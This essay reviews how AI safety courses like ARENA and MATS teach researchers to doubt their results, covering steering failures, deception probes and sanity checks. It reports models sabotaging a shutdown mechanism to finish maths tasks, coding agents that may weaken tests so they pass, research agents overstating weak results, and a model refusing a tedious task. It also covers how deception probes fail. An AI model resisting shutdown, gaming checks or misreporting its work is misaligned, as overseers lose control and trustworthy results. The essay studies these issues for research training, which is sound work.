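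In the ARENA exercise, students get a steering experiment that has failed and have to work out what is going wrong inside the model, and why. A steering experiment can fail for many reasons, including these:

- The vector is too short. If the two sets of responses follow the same prompts, the activations on the prompt tokens are identical and their difference is zero. A student who averages over 40 prompt tokens as well as 10 response tokens will get a vector only a fifth as long as it should be.
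- The vector is too strong. The model then writes nonsense, which a rating model may count as "not misaligned".
- The vector represents something else, such as a sinister tone, so the model sounds villainous while giving sensible advice.
- The code adds the vector at the wrong layer, or to the prompt but not to the tokens the model generates.

If the vector is too short, multiplying it by five should make it work, but if it is already too strong, that will make the output worse, which the student can confirm by reading a few answers. A student who only tries settings until the misalignment score goes up may never find out which explanation was right.

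The exercise is easier than a real project in one respect, because the student knows from the start that something is wrong. It is harder to spot a flaw in a steering experiment that seems to have worked. Students would get better practice at that from an unlabelled mixture of sound and flawed results.

### Resisting shutdown, or finishing the task

In the "Science of Misalignment" set, students examine a result that looks alarming and consider whether it has a more ordinary explanation. One of the two case studies comes from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Students vary features of the environment to find out whether the model is misaligned or just confused.

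Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) reported the original finding in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. They gave each model a series of simple maths problems and warned it partway through that its computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. Another OpenAI model, codex-mini, did so in 47% of runs even though they had told it to allow the shutdown with the task unfinished. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a similar instruction, complied every time.

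The models might have resisted shutdown to survive or to finish their maths problems. To test the first explanation, Schlatter and colleagues warned models that they would "never run again" after a shutdown. Resistance increased substantially in every model tested. But the researchers thought the models had probably recognised this unrealistic scenario as fiction, so the result was hard to interpret.

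In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda then studied a similar environment. They read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before acting and found concerns about finishing the task or losing work. If those concerns caused the resistance to shutdown, making the priorities clear should stop it. They tested each version of the environment 1,000 times and counted how often Gemini immediately asked for the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown.

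| What the model was told | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Only that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down | 7% |
| Also, in advance, that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Also that this took priority over all other instructions, and that it should keep asking for problems | 100% |
| The same, but that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

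Rajamanoharan and Nanda also tested the last three versions on o3 and o4-mini, 500 times each, and both models always complied. This was a good check because they had written the clearer instructions with Gemini in mind, and the wording might have worked only on Gemini.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if Gemini immediately asked for the next problem, which it did in 7% of runs. The other 93% weren't necessarily sabotage, because non-compliance also included trying to save its answers or submit them early. Schlatter and colleagues counted only successful sabotage, so a student can't compare the two sets of figures directly.

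The jump from 84% to 100% also has two possible causes, since the researchers changed two things at once. They told Gemini that the shutdown had priority, and they told it to keep asking for problems, because it had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing. They emphasise the first change in their conclusions. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, summarises the same experiment as showing the effect of telling models how to shut down. A student could find out which change mattered by testing each separately.

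The test with the threat of replacement might have missed a mild preference for survival, because clear instructions had already raised compliance to 100%. Adding the threat to the version with 84% compliance would have been a better test, because a preference for survival could have lowered that figure more easily. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a mild preference is possible, and conclude only that this environment is too sensitive to its instructions to provide good evidence of one.

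A commenter on Palisade's post reached a similar view in a different way. The commenter guessed that reasoning models act as if they will be graded at the end of the task, as in training. If so, a prompt that awarded points for allowing a shutdown should lead them to allow it. With such a prompt, o3 did not avoid shutdown in any of 100 runs. This result is especially useful because the commenter had developed the prompt on other models.

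BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes how a participant in a one-week project sprint repeated the experiments from both sides of the dispute on o4-mini. With Palisade's prompt, the model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with Palisade's 23.4%. With prompts based on Google DeepMind's, it never resisted in 100 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

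According to Thorstad, a later Palisade study of thirteen models found that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to comply reduced the rate to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction said that shutdown took priority over literally everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

Palisade and Nanda now agree that the models were mostly trying to finish their task, and Palisade says it never claimed they had a general drive to survive. But a commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that people should worry about exactly this, because avoiding shutdown in order to finish a task follows the same reasoning that could make more capable systems dangerous. The commenter added that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action that such reasoning might lead to. One of the investigators replied that pursuing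 one assigned task is different from a general tendency to preserve oneself, and that this case is no longer evidence of that general tendency.

Readers also need to know how many prompts the researchers tried, because someone who searches long enough can probably find a prompt that produces or removes almost any behaviour. Palisade says it found the resistance on about its second attempt, which makes cherry-picking less likely, but readers could not tell that from the result alone.

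### Coding agents and their tests

ARENA used to advise students to do the exercises without an AI coding assistant. The 2026 material leans towards letting them use language models to move faster and do only the exercises that seem worthwhile. Nanda's September 2025 guide is stricter. He lets people use a chatbot as a tutor but tells them not to copy its code, because the goal is to learn, not to complete the exercises.

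For research, Nanda does encourage AI coding tools. His MATS scholars had become much better within about six months, which he attributed in good part to better language models. In 2025 he preferred an editor that makes the AI's code easy to read to a more independent agent, but he would use the agent for throwaway experiments and first drafts.

ARENA's announcement says that agents are good at writing a decent first version of an experiment, but warns that they may change the test to make it pass if they keep revising. Suppose a student asks an agent to make a happiness vector that raises GPT-2's average rating by two points out of ten. After several failures, the agent might lower the threshold to half a point, drop the prompts that didn't work, or tell the rating model to be more generous. The student would then get a passing test and a convincing plot, just as they would if the vector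 had worked.

The student can make this harder by writing the test first, keeping it where the agent can't edit it, and running it again on new prompts at the end. These steps also help the student resist adjusting the test themselves.

Rewriting important experiments by hand, as Nanda advises, also protects against ordinary bugs. It works best if students start from a written description of the experiment and don't look at the agent's code, because otherwise they may copy the mistake they are trying to find. If the two versions give different results, at least one is wrong, but matching results don't rule out a flaw in the description, which might specify happy prompts that are longer than the sad ones.

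Students can also ask a language model to criticize their work and, as Nanda does, present it as someone else's to get franker criticism. His guide recommends giving one model's answer to another and asking for the answer's strengths and weaknesses. If two models raise the same point independently, he thinks it probably isn't made up.

### Agents that do the whole project

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents have to judge their own results. The researchers took the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and additional computing power to produce a paper. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

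The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. They said the choices of data and experiments were unprincipled and the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

Many of the agents' mistakes would be familiar to a mentor. They had ideas close to the original authors' ideas, but rejected them after testing them on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand. They then presented these weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach. They also stopped early, with less than half of their credit spent, although their papers hadn't met their own standards.

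Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to send drafts to AI reviewers. In dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviewers noticed many of the problems that the human authors later raised. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing work, when they needed to design a better experiment or start again.

This suggests that an AI critic may be more useful than Nanda expected when he wrote that asking one to attack an argument probably wouldn't work. But the student still has to act on the criticism. If the criticism is that the happiness vector may only track exclamation marks, the student has to block exclamation marks and rerun the experiment, not repeat the agents' mistake by just adding "the vector may partly reflect punctuation" to the limitations section.

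Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures, so the first setup probably didn't cause them. They plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may do better.

Agents do much better when they have a clear score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, as measured by public benchmarks. The best methods reduced it significantly. An ARENA exercise with a test attached is closer to this task than to the one the agents failed. The more of this work agents can do, the more students need to practise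 choosing the test and deciding whether passing it means anything.

### Should ARENA become a series of sprints?

In *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a research manager at MATS who had been a participant and a teaching assistant at ARENA argued that the course teaches the wrong skills. Its exercises are small, and each has a correct answer and a ready-made test, so students don't have to deal with uncertainty or make the decisions that real research requires.

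The proposal would make the existing notebooks a prerequisite and replace most of the course with four one-week research sprints. The first three would cover interpretability, evaluations, and training models to show a particular behaviour, and participants would choose the topic of the fourth. An optional week beforehand would cover practical skills, such as using coding agents and estimating how much computing power an experiment needs. MATS fellows could mentor for a week at a time.

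One former participant largely agreed. They thought most of the really valuable technical material would fit into a week, and said solving the exercises hadn't helped them much with research. They had gained more from becoming confident and meeting people. They thought the hard parts of research were asking good questions and designing good experiments.

James, one of ARENA's organisers, liked the idea of sprints but wanted them in a separate programme. He expected sprints to work better than the current course for people who already knew the material, but he doubted that enough people would finish the notebooks on their own to qualify. He thought beginners would need more help from teaching assistants in a sprint. He also pointed out that many programmes already offer research, while fewer teach technical skills. An organiser of ARBOx, a two-week version of ARENA, also saw sprints as a useful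 next step after a course.

Another commenter worried about time, since participants would have forgotten some of the material and software problems could take hours to fix. Organisers would therefore probably have to supply 20-to-30-hour projects with concrete goals. But participants make fewer decisions when organisers define more of the project in advance.

Sprints would expose students to more uncertainty, but wouldn't necessarily teach them to doubt their results. Someone who finds a happiness vector on Thursday and presents it on Friday has little time to look for evidence against it, and if nobody else checks it, they may never learn that it was wrong. A sprint could instead begin with a published claim and a published challenge to it, as the BlueDot participant's did. That participant could check the code against a known result, then had to work out which explanation the evidence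 supported.

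## Lawrence Chan's three pieces of advice, 2026

Students in a one-week sprint can't investigate every result at length, but they have time for a few short checks. Between 2 and 4 April 2026, during a writing residency called Inkhaven, Lawrence Chan published three posts on the feedback he most often gives junior collaborators: do quick sanity checks, say precisely what you want to say, and ask why one more time. In *Touch reality as soon as possible*, he had already urged newcomers to test their ideas early. Chan thinks people can take each piece of advice too far, so every post explains where he would stop.

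The posts drew little comment at first. One reader thought the first post's title should name the advice, and the post also appeared under the title *My most common research advice: do quick sanity checks*. The third post had no comments on GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong, a day after Chan published it.

### Quick sanity checks

Chan has seen researchers lose days or weeks to mistakes they would have caught by looking at the data. One of his examples is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. With ten discs, the shortest solution takes 1,023 moves. A researcher who asks a language model to write out every move and scores its answer zero might conclude that it can't follow the procedure. But in the answer Chan shows, Claude Opus 4 scored zero because it refused the task, calling it "extremely tedious and error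 prone", even though it demonstrated that it could implement the algorithm.

A rough correlation can be just as useful. Suppose a researcher thinks weaker models fail to do a task secretly because they mention the secret in their output. The researcher can search the outputs for phrases such as "hidden task" and compare how often models get caught when those phrases appear and when they don't. Chan thinks it is premature to spend half an hour having another AI score every output when a quicker check would catch many of the same problems.

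He also recommends small, made-up examples. When he was a teaching assistant, students could have caught perhaps half the bugs they brought him by walking through a search algorithm on a graph with four points. Such examples also help with theory. Someone who thinks the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, is a distance can test that on two coins. The divergence is 0.51 (using natural logarithms) from a fair coin to one that lands heads 90% of the time, but 0.37 in the other direction, whereas a distance would be the same both ways.

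A rough calculation with made-up figures shows why Chan insists on speed. Suppose a ten-minute check has a 10% chance of finding a mistake that would otherwise waste 40 hours. On average, it saves four hours. If a further three-hour investigation has only a 2% chance of finding another such mistake, it saves 48 minutes on average and isn't worth doing yet. Longer checks become more worthwhile before publication, because a published mistake wastes other people's time as well. Chan wants researchers to publish their data and some examples so that readers can run quick checks of their own.

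### A deception probe that scores 95%

In an invented example, a student asks a chat model trivia questions, using some system prompts that tell it to be honest and others that tell it to lie. The student labels each answer "honest" or "deceptive" according to the system prompt, then trains a linear probe on the activations at the last token of each answer. The probe classifies 380 of 400 new answers correctly, and the student writes, "Our probe detects deception in language models with 95% accuracy."

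Four checks, from the least work to the most, could count against this claim.

| Check | Extra work | What to expect if the probe is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Read 20 answers with each label | No code | Nearly all the "deceptive" answers are false and nearly all the "honest" ones are true |
| Count the labels | One line of code | Always guessing the commoner label scores far below 95% |
| Shuffle the labels and start again | Retraining the probe | The new probe does no better than guessing |
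| Train a classifier on word counts | Building a second classifier | It scores well below 95% |

When the student reads 20 of the "deceptive" answers, six turn out to be correct, because the model ignored the instruction to lie. This happens in real experiments too. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, also using system prompts that told the models to be honest or to lie. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model may have answered correctly. In the two models where Kumar compared these answers with successful lies, the probes distinguished both from honest answers equally well, with an AUROC of at least 0.998. The probes therefore seem to detect the model's state under a deceptive prompt, whether or not it goes on to lie. That state could be an intention to deceive or just a trace of the prompt.

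The student has to change the claim to: "Our probe detects whether this model received an instruction to lie, with 95% accuracy."

Next, the student counts the labels in the test set and finds 240 "deceptive" answers and 160 "honest" ones. Always guessing "deceptive" would score 60%, so the probe passes this check. But the count also confirms that the probe agrees with the labels too often to be a good lie detector. If 30% of the 240 "deceptive" answers are true, a perfect lie detector would disagree with 72 of the labels and score only 82%.

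The probe classifies 236 of the 240 "deceptive" answers correctly and 144 of the 160 "honest" ones. The claim becomes "On trivia questions, our probe flags 98% of this model's answers under an instruction to lie and 10% of its answers under an instruction to be honest." The 10% matters a lot if anyone wants to use the probe as an alarm. If only one answer in a hundred came from a model instructed to lie, about 91% of the alarms would be false.

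The student then shuffles all the labels, and trains and tests the probe again. Because 60% of the labels are "deceptive", guessing can score from 40% to 60%, depending on how often the guess is "deceptive". The new probe passes because its score of 53% is within that range. A score of 90% might have meant that the code was testing the probe on the same examples it was trained on, where it could have memorised the shuffled labels.

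*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a clear pass on the task of telling whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. The control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, and the real ones reached at least 99.97%. The student can add to the claim, "The same procedure with shuffled labels scores 53%."

Finally, the student trains a classifier only on how often each word occurs in an answer. It scores 88%, perhaps because the model writes "definitely" more often when it lies. Most of the probe's accuracy can therefore be matched without access to the model's internals, though this doesn't prove that the probe relies on the same words. The student adds: "A classifier that sees only word counts scores 88%."

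A probe that passes this last check may still be responding to the prompt. In Kumar's experiments, a classifier given only the text reached an AUROC of about 0.56 at best, barely better than guessing.

### Saying precisely what the result is

The student now has a claim several sentences long and may be tempted to bury it under the results of every check. In *Common research advice 2*, Chan describes a conversation he often has with junior researchers. He reads a section with many paragraphs and five to ten figures, can't work out its point, and asks what they are trying to say. They give him a clear, concise answer, and he suggests writing that down. He thinks about half the time they already knew the point and just hadn't put it in the text.

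So Chan tells people to state the main claim prominently, in the title if possible, and to move anything that distracts from it to a footnote or an appendix. The student could title the write-up "A linear probe detects instructions to lie" and leave the shuffled-label result for later in the text. Trying to write a title this specific can also expose a weak result, which a vague word like "deception" could hide because it covers several claims.

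Chan applies the same advice to figures. If the claim is that longer chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before answering) are easier to monitor, he suggests plotting length against ease of monitoring. He removes decoration such as shadows and unnecessary legends, and sometimes averages a model's performance across tasks instead of showing each one.

Averaging could hide the results a sceptical reader most needs to see. If the deception probe scored 98% on trivia questions and 50% on questions about company accounts, the average of 74% would be far from both scores. Chan allows detail as long as the reader can still pick out the main claim, or the detail is in a separate figure.

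He warns that people can cut too much. Readers may need background to understand a claim, and repetition helps those who skim. He thinks a figure has probably lost too much content if one sentence can sum up everything in it. His example is a chart that Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, used to justify investing in the office company WeWork. It showed hypothetical future earnings, with no real data and no scale on the vertical axis. A single bar labelled "95%" would show real data, but readers would learn little more from it than from a sentence giving the number. The student could instead plot the probe's scores for individual answers and mark the six that were correct despite the instruction to lie.

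### Asking why one more time

In his third post, Chan describes research as a loop. Researchers test their hypotheses against data, look for results that don't fit any of them, and come up with new hypotheses to explain those results. He judges how far someone has got by how many levels of natural "why" questions they can answer.

Chan used to call this "being skeptical", but decided the phrase didn't convey the skill involved. He credits the new wording to Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A student can follow an instruction to be sceptical by feeling doubtful or adding "may" to a sentence. If they are instead asked why the probe works, they have to come up with an explanation, which will imply something about data they haven't collected yet. Neel Nanda had reached a similar conclusion when he gave beginners exercises instead of just telling them to doubt more.

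There are at least three reasons why the student's probe might work, and they make different predictions about which answers it will flag.

| New data | If it detects an intention to deceive | If it detects answers the model knows are false | If it detects an instruction to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Despite an instruction to lie, the model answers correctly | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| With no such instruction, the model lies to earn a reward | Yes | Yes | No |
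| A user asks for a wrong option for a quiz, and the model supplies one | No | Yes | No |

The student collects a hundred new answers of each kind. The probe flags 97 in the first row, 12 in the second and 9 in the third. The last two figures are close to the probe's usual false-alarm rate of 10%, so only the instruction to lie explains all three results. The student changes the claim to "On trivia questions, our probe detects whether this model's system prompt told it to lie. It missed 88 of 100 lies that the model told to earn a reward."

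Asking why one more time means asking why the instruction would still affect the activations at the end of the answer. The model might be using the instruction to keep up the lie, or any striking instruction might leave a trace there. To find out, the student could take true answers that the model gave under the honest prompt and place them after the lying prompt. If the probe flags those as well, it can flag an answer even when the model isn't lying.

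von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, did a similar test on eight probes from earlier papers. They had three language models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and built a dataset of 8,916 true and false answers. At first, anyone could tell which answers were false from the system prompt alone, which is also the flaw in the student's data. The researchers therefore placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt, and many of the probes failed.

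They then tested possible reasons for the failures. In one dataset, the model has to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The true answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, and the false one as "[11]", which follows it. A probe that detects whether an answer follows the instruction, instead of whether it is true, will label the false answer true and the true answer false. Two other datasets separated truth from what the model was likely to say, and from what the character it was playing believed.

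Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new probe on simple facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions, and it passed all three. But they knew which confounds they were looking for, so other researchers still need to test the probe on confounds they didn't consider.

A result can change greatly on new data. Kumar's probe for the largest Gemma 3 model had an AUROC of almost 1 on the kind of data it was trained on, but 0.147 on a benchmark of answers that contradict the model's own beliefs. Guessing would give about 0.5, so the probe usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Probes also failed when the model wrote in an unfamiliar style, such as a pirate's. Training on four styles raised the average AUROC on four others to about 0.98, so at least this failure was mostly due to narrow training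 data. For probes that detect malicious requests, *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports accuracy above 98% on familiar data and drops of 15 to 99 percentage points on other data.

One response is to use narrower tools and make narrower claims about them. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that organisations should decide which kind of deception worries them and use a probe suited to it. Choosing the best probe for each kind raised the score by 0.108, compared with 0.032 for a single universal probe. They chose the probes after seeing the results, which inflates the larger figure, but their experiments on synthetic data suggest that similar gains are possible when the kind of deception is known in advance.

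The word "deception" is hard to justify even if the probe generalises. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which means trying to create a false belief in order to achieve something. They compare some cases to a dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need the toilet. The dog may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden. Similarly, a model that follows an instruction to lie may be playing a part without trying to mislead anyone. The student's final claim avoids this problem by mentioning only the instruction.

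Chan asks only one more "why" than a researcher would by default, because the questions multiply. If every answer raises three more questions, three levels contain 39 questions (3 + 9 + 27). In his experience, two levels are enough for a blog post and three for the central ideas of a paper that he hopes to build on. He would focus on questions whose answers could change the main conclusion, though he admits he has no great advice on recognising them. Too many questions can also feel hostile, especially to a new collaborator, so he suggests explaining that you think the work is strong and want to be confident in it.

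Chan's limit of one more level of questions may be too low for some beginners. He says nearly everyone he works with can already answer the first level, so one more takes them to the second. A student working alone may not have asked the first-level questions yet, and would stop after those.

### What other fields already check

Much of this advice is older than interpretability's current methods. David Duvenaud's *Sanity Checks* (2013), a set of slides from his time at Cambridge, begins with a bug in a published study of how prawns move in groups. The code was meant to thin out the measurements within each of 102 experiments, but each pass through a loop threw away half of the remaining experiments until only one was left. The researchers later corrected and republished the study.

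Duvenaud recommends comparing every method with a few very simple ones, each of which can expose a particular problem:

- A random guesser should score at chance. If it doesn't, there is a bug in the evaluation code.
- Always guessing the average or commonest answer shows whether the problem is too easy.
- Copying the label of the most similar training example can reveal that test examples have leaked into the training set, because it will find their exact copies.

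He also suggests running the method on a dataset with no signal, which serves the same purpose as shuffling the labels, and on one so easy that any working method should succeed. For the easy test, the student could train a probe to tell English answers from French ones. If the probe fails, the activations are probably wrong. Many of these tests can detect a bug without anyone reading the code. Duvenaud says more thorough precautions, such as rewriting the code until it is short and simple, work but slow people down.

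Ehud Reiter, who studies computer-generated language, recommends spending an hour or two looking through the data, the model's output and the evaluation results. In *Do a sanity check on your experiments* (December 2025), he describes a student whose simple model scored 100% on a difficult task. He told the student that test answers had probably leaked into the training data. When his group tried to reproduce experiments from five papers, it found bugs, reporting errors or similar problems in all five. In one case, a software bug gave two systems identical scores. Like Chan, Reiter doesn't expect most academics to check everything, because that would take too long.

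These checks apply to all machine learning, including interpretability, but they mostly test whether a score is correct. Someone who builds a spam filter can often stop there, because a filter that scores 95% on a fair sample of new email does what its maker claims. The student also claims to know what the probe detects, and that claim can be false even if the code has no bugs and the 95% is accurate. Interpretability therefore needs extra controls, such as the randomly weighted networks that researchers used to test saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends testing each finding against explicit alternative explanations of what the network is computing, as the student did with the three kinds of new data.

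### When checking becomes a ritual

A list of checks can give beginners false confidence. *In research, don't do things you don't see the point of* (2022) describes students who copy procedures from published papers without knowing what the procedures do. They assume that other people see the point, and when they publish, the next students copy them. Chan mentions a similar danger, that whole fields end up doing "cargo cult science", which has the outward form of science but not the substance. One of his examples is psychological research on 5-HTTLPR, a stretch of DNA in the serotonin transporter gene that varies from person to person.

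Shuffling labels is already a standard control for probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising the words. They measured a probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. Some probes with similar accuracy on the real task differed widely in selectivity.

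Other researchers soon found problems with the control itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls, but objects that the random task is unlike real language because it gives each word only one label, even a word such as "love" that can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random task fell substantially when the network had random weights. This shouldn't happen if success on that task depends only on the probe, so a low selectivity score may be partly due to the network.

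High selectivity can also mislead. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it indicates that the network encodes the property in question. The student's probe scored 95% with real labels and 53% with shuffled ones, a difference of 42 points, yet it detected the instruction instead of deception. Shuffling breaks the connection between the activations and everything that goes with the label, so it can't show which of those things the probe uses.

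A better control is designed to address a specific worry. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success from a model's activations at different positions in its reasoning. Success rates vary by position, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. The real probes still beat the control probes, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another.

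If the deception student also shuffled labels only among answers with the same system prompt, no label would change, because those answers all have the same one. The student would learn that the dataset can't separate deception from the prompt, and that no further analysis of it will help. A student who ran the ordinary shuffle because everyone else does would have recorded a pass and missed the problem.

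This is a reason to understand the checks as well as run them. Standard checklists catch common mistakes, and a student who has to run one can't skip it because the result looks good. Before each check, the student can write down which mistake it would reveal and how that mistake would affect the score. Nobody can do this for a mistake they haven't imagined, and few checklists would include counting how many prawn experiments are left at the end of a loop. For those mistakes, Duvenaud advises noticing when you are confused and looking at the details until they stop surprising you.

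## What is known about whether the teaching works

There appears to be no controlled study of whether any of this teaching makes interpretability research more reliable. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited 17 training programmes, including MATS and ARENA. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. None had specified its measures of success before a cohort began, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

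The available evidence is indirect and comes from surveys of participants, papers that test whether the field's findings hold up, and experiments on similar habits in psychology and medicine.

### What participants report

ARENA surveyed all 29 participants in its seventh run just before it began and on the last day. Their average confidence in mechanistic interpretability rose from 3.7 to 7.0 out of 10, and their confidence in identifying circuits, the parts of a model that together produce a behaviour, rose from 4.2 to 8.7. They thought learning the interpretability material on their own would have taken 3.2 weeks, compared with one week on the course. They rated their enjoyment of the programme at 9.7.

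Participants' confidence is weak evidence of how well they doubt their own results, although people who have just built a transformer and replicated several papers surely know more than they did before. A student who has learned how activation patching can mislead might reasonably feel less sure of identifying a circuit, so good teaching could lower the confidence score. ARENA also asked participants how accurately they had judged their own knowledge at the start, and roughly equal numbers said too high, too low and about right. These answers are self-assessments too, so they can't be used to correct the original ratings.

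The run also ended three weeks before ARENA announced its exercises on failed and ambiguous experiments, so these figures don't measure the effect of those exercises. After the 2023 run, O'Rourke and McDougall said they wanted to measure learning by something other than self-reporting, but the report on the seventh run still relies mainly on its two surveys.

MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 68% had published alignment research during or since MATS, most often as a LessWrong post, and 78% said their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened otherwise. The question closest to reliability was about the quality of their publication, which 8% said MATS had made "much higher". They were judging their own work, and they could have meant that it was clearer or more ambitious rather than more reliable. MATS also reported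 that participants in the winter 2023 to 2024 programme rated their research taste 1.35 points higher out of 10 than before, but people who choose bad experiments may also think they have good taste.

A later survey, from 2025, is part of *MATS fellow selection*, an analysis dated 10 May 2026. The analysis names no author, but it uses confidential application data and refers to MATS as "we", so someone working for MATS evidently produced it. Its notes mention a "project memory", which suggests that a coding agent did some of the work.

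Two claims on the MATS page about that survey need one of Lawrence Chan's quick sanity checks. The page's breakdown by cohort shows all 18 respondents from one cohort working at leading AI companies and 94% of them working at AI safety organisations. A safety job at such a company might count as both, but 100% is hard to believe and probably reflects a coding error. The page also says that alumni credited MATS with connections and credentials more than with skills. But better skills were the most common single answer, with 32 mentions, ahead of a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The claim is true only if the last three are combined. The page does note that successful alumni were more likely to reply.

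Neel Nanda has similar evidence about his own stream. In August 2025 he told applicants that the median participant rated his five-week exploration phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. By then he had mentored 50 junior researchers. Seven of his former scholars did interpretability research at leading AI companies, two led teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and all his recent scholars had published at a top conference.

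### Why jobs and papers don't measure truth

A wrong paper adds as much to these totals as a right one. Conference reviewers rarely rerun experiments, so they can catch a missing control more easily than a bug or a test that the researchers left out of the paper.

Counting papers could make successful teaching look harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 students with no training in doubt publish 15 papers, six of which are wrong. Another 20 students receive the training, abandon most of their false results, and publish ten papers, one of which is wrong. Both groups publish nine correct papers, but the error rate is 40% in the untrained group and 10% in the trained group. Because the trained group publishes a third fewer papers, a programme that counted only publications might cancel the training.

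Jobs don't provide much independent evidence, because employers look at publications and mentors' references. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* notes that publishing is a narrow outcome, which also depends on the mentor, the project and what fellows do afterwards. Mentors' ratings of fellows are closer to the research itself, but they don't score accuracy separately. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* lists the four qualities they cover: domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. A mentor who values accuracy may count it under research execution, but nobody checks the ratings against whether the fellow's findings were true.

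### Selection can look like teaching

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, a member of its staff wrote in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. A programme that selective would have successful alumni even if it taught them nothing. MATS advertises that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, but some would have done so anyway. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks people that motivated are the most likely to have entered the field without the programme, so MATS may be presenting the effect of its selection as the effect of its programme.

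MATS's accounts also conflict on whether its fellows are improving. The staff member wrote in the same post that measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had consistently risen. *MATS fellow selection* reports average ratings between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in all four cohorts it compares, with no clear improvement. Neither account would settle the question, because mentors may expect more as fellows get better. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* acknowledges that nobody can observe fellows' quality directly.

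*MATS fellow selection* can't show whether mentors who emphasise scepticism get more reliable work from their fellows, because it leaves Nanda's stream out of its comparisons between streams. He does appear in its analyses of the whole applicant pool. One of these, MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, follows 23 of his trainees who were also in the general application process for summer 2026, including the 14 who had failed the central filter.

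Of the 23 trainees, 13 (57%) were ranked by at least one stream as someone it might take, compared with 19% of all 791 applicants who reached the last stage of the empirical track. The trainees' average application score was 2.42, almost the same as the larger group's 2.46, so the score doesn't explain the difference.

Nanda's training may explain why mentors wanted these people, but he had already chosen them using his long research task, which could reveal ability that an application score misses. Mentors may also have been impressed that he had picked them, and some of the rankings may have come from his own stream. With only 23 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 74%. Even a clear effect would show only that the training made mentors more likely to want these people, which might have little to do with how reliable their findings were.

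### Comparing people who just got in with people who just missed

Thomas-Walters suggests an easy way to separate the effects of teaching from those of selection, called a regression discontinuity design. Programmes score their applicants and accept those above a cutoff, and people just above it are probably much like people just below. If those who got in do much better over the next 18 months, the programme probably helped. She would measure who works full-time on AI safety and, secondarily, who has published. Researchers can look up both without a survey.

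The design depends on scores being nearly arbitrary around the cutoff, and some evidence suggests they are. Chan collected a senior researcher's early and later assessments of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average rating barely changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points out of ten. Of the two people who turned out strongest, one was first rated "somewhat above average" and the other "below average".

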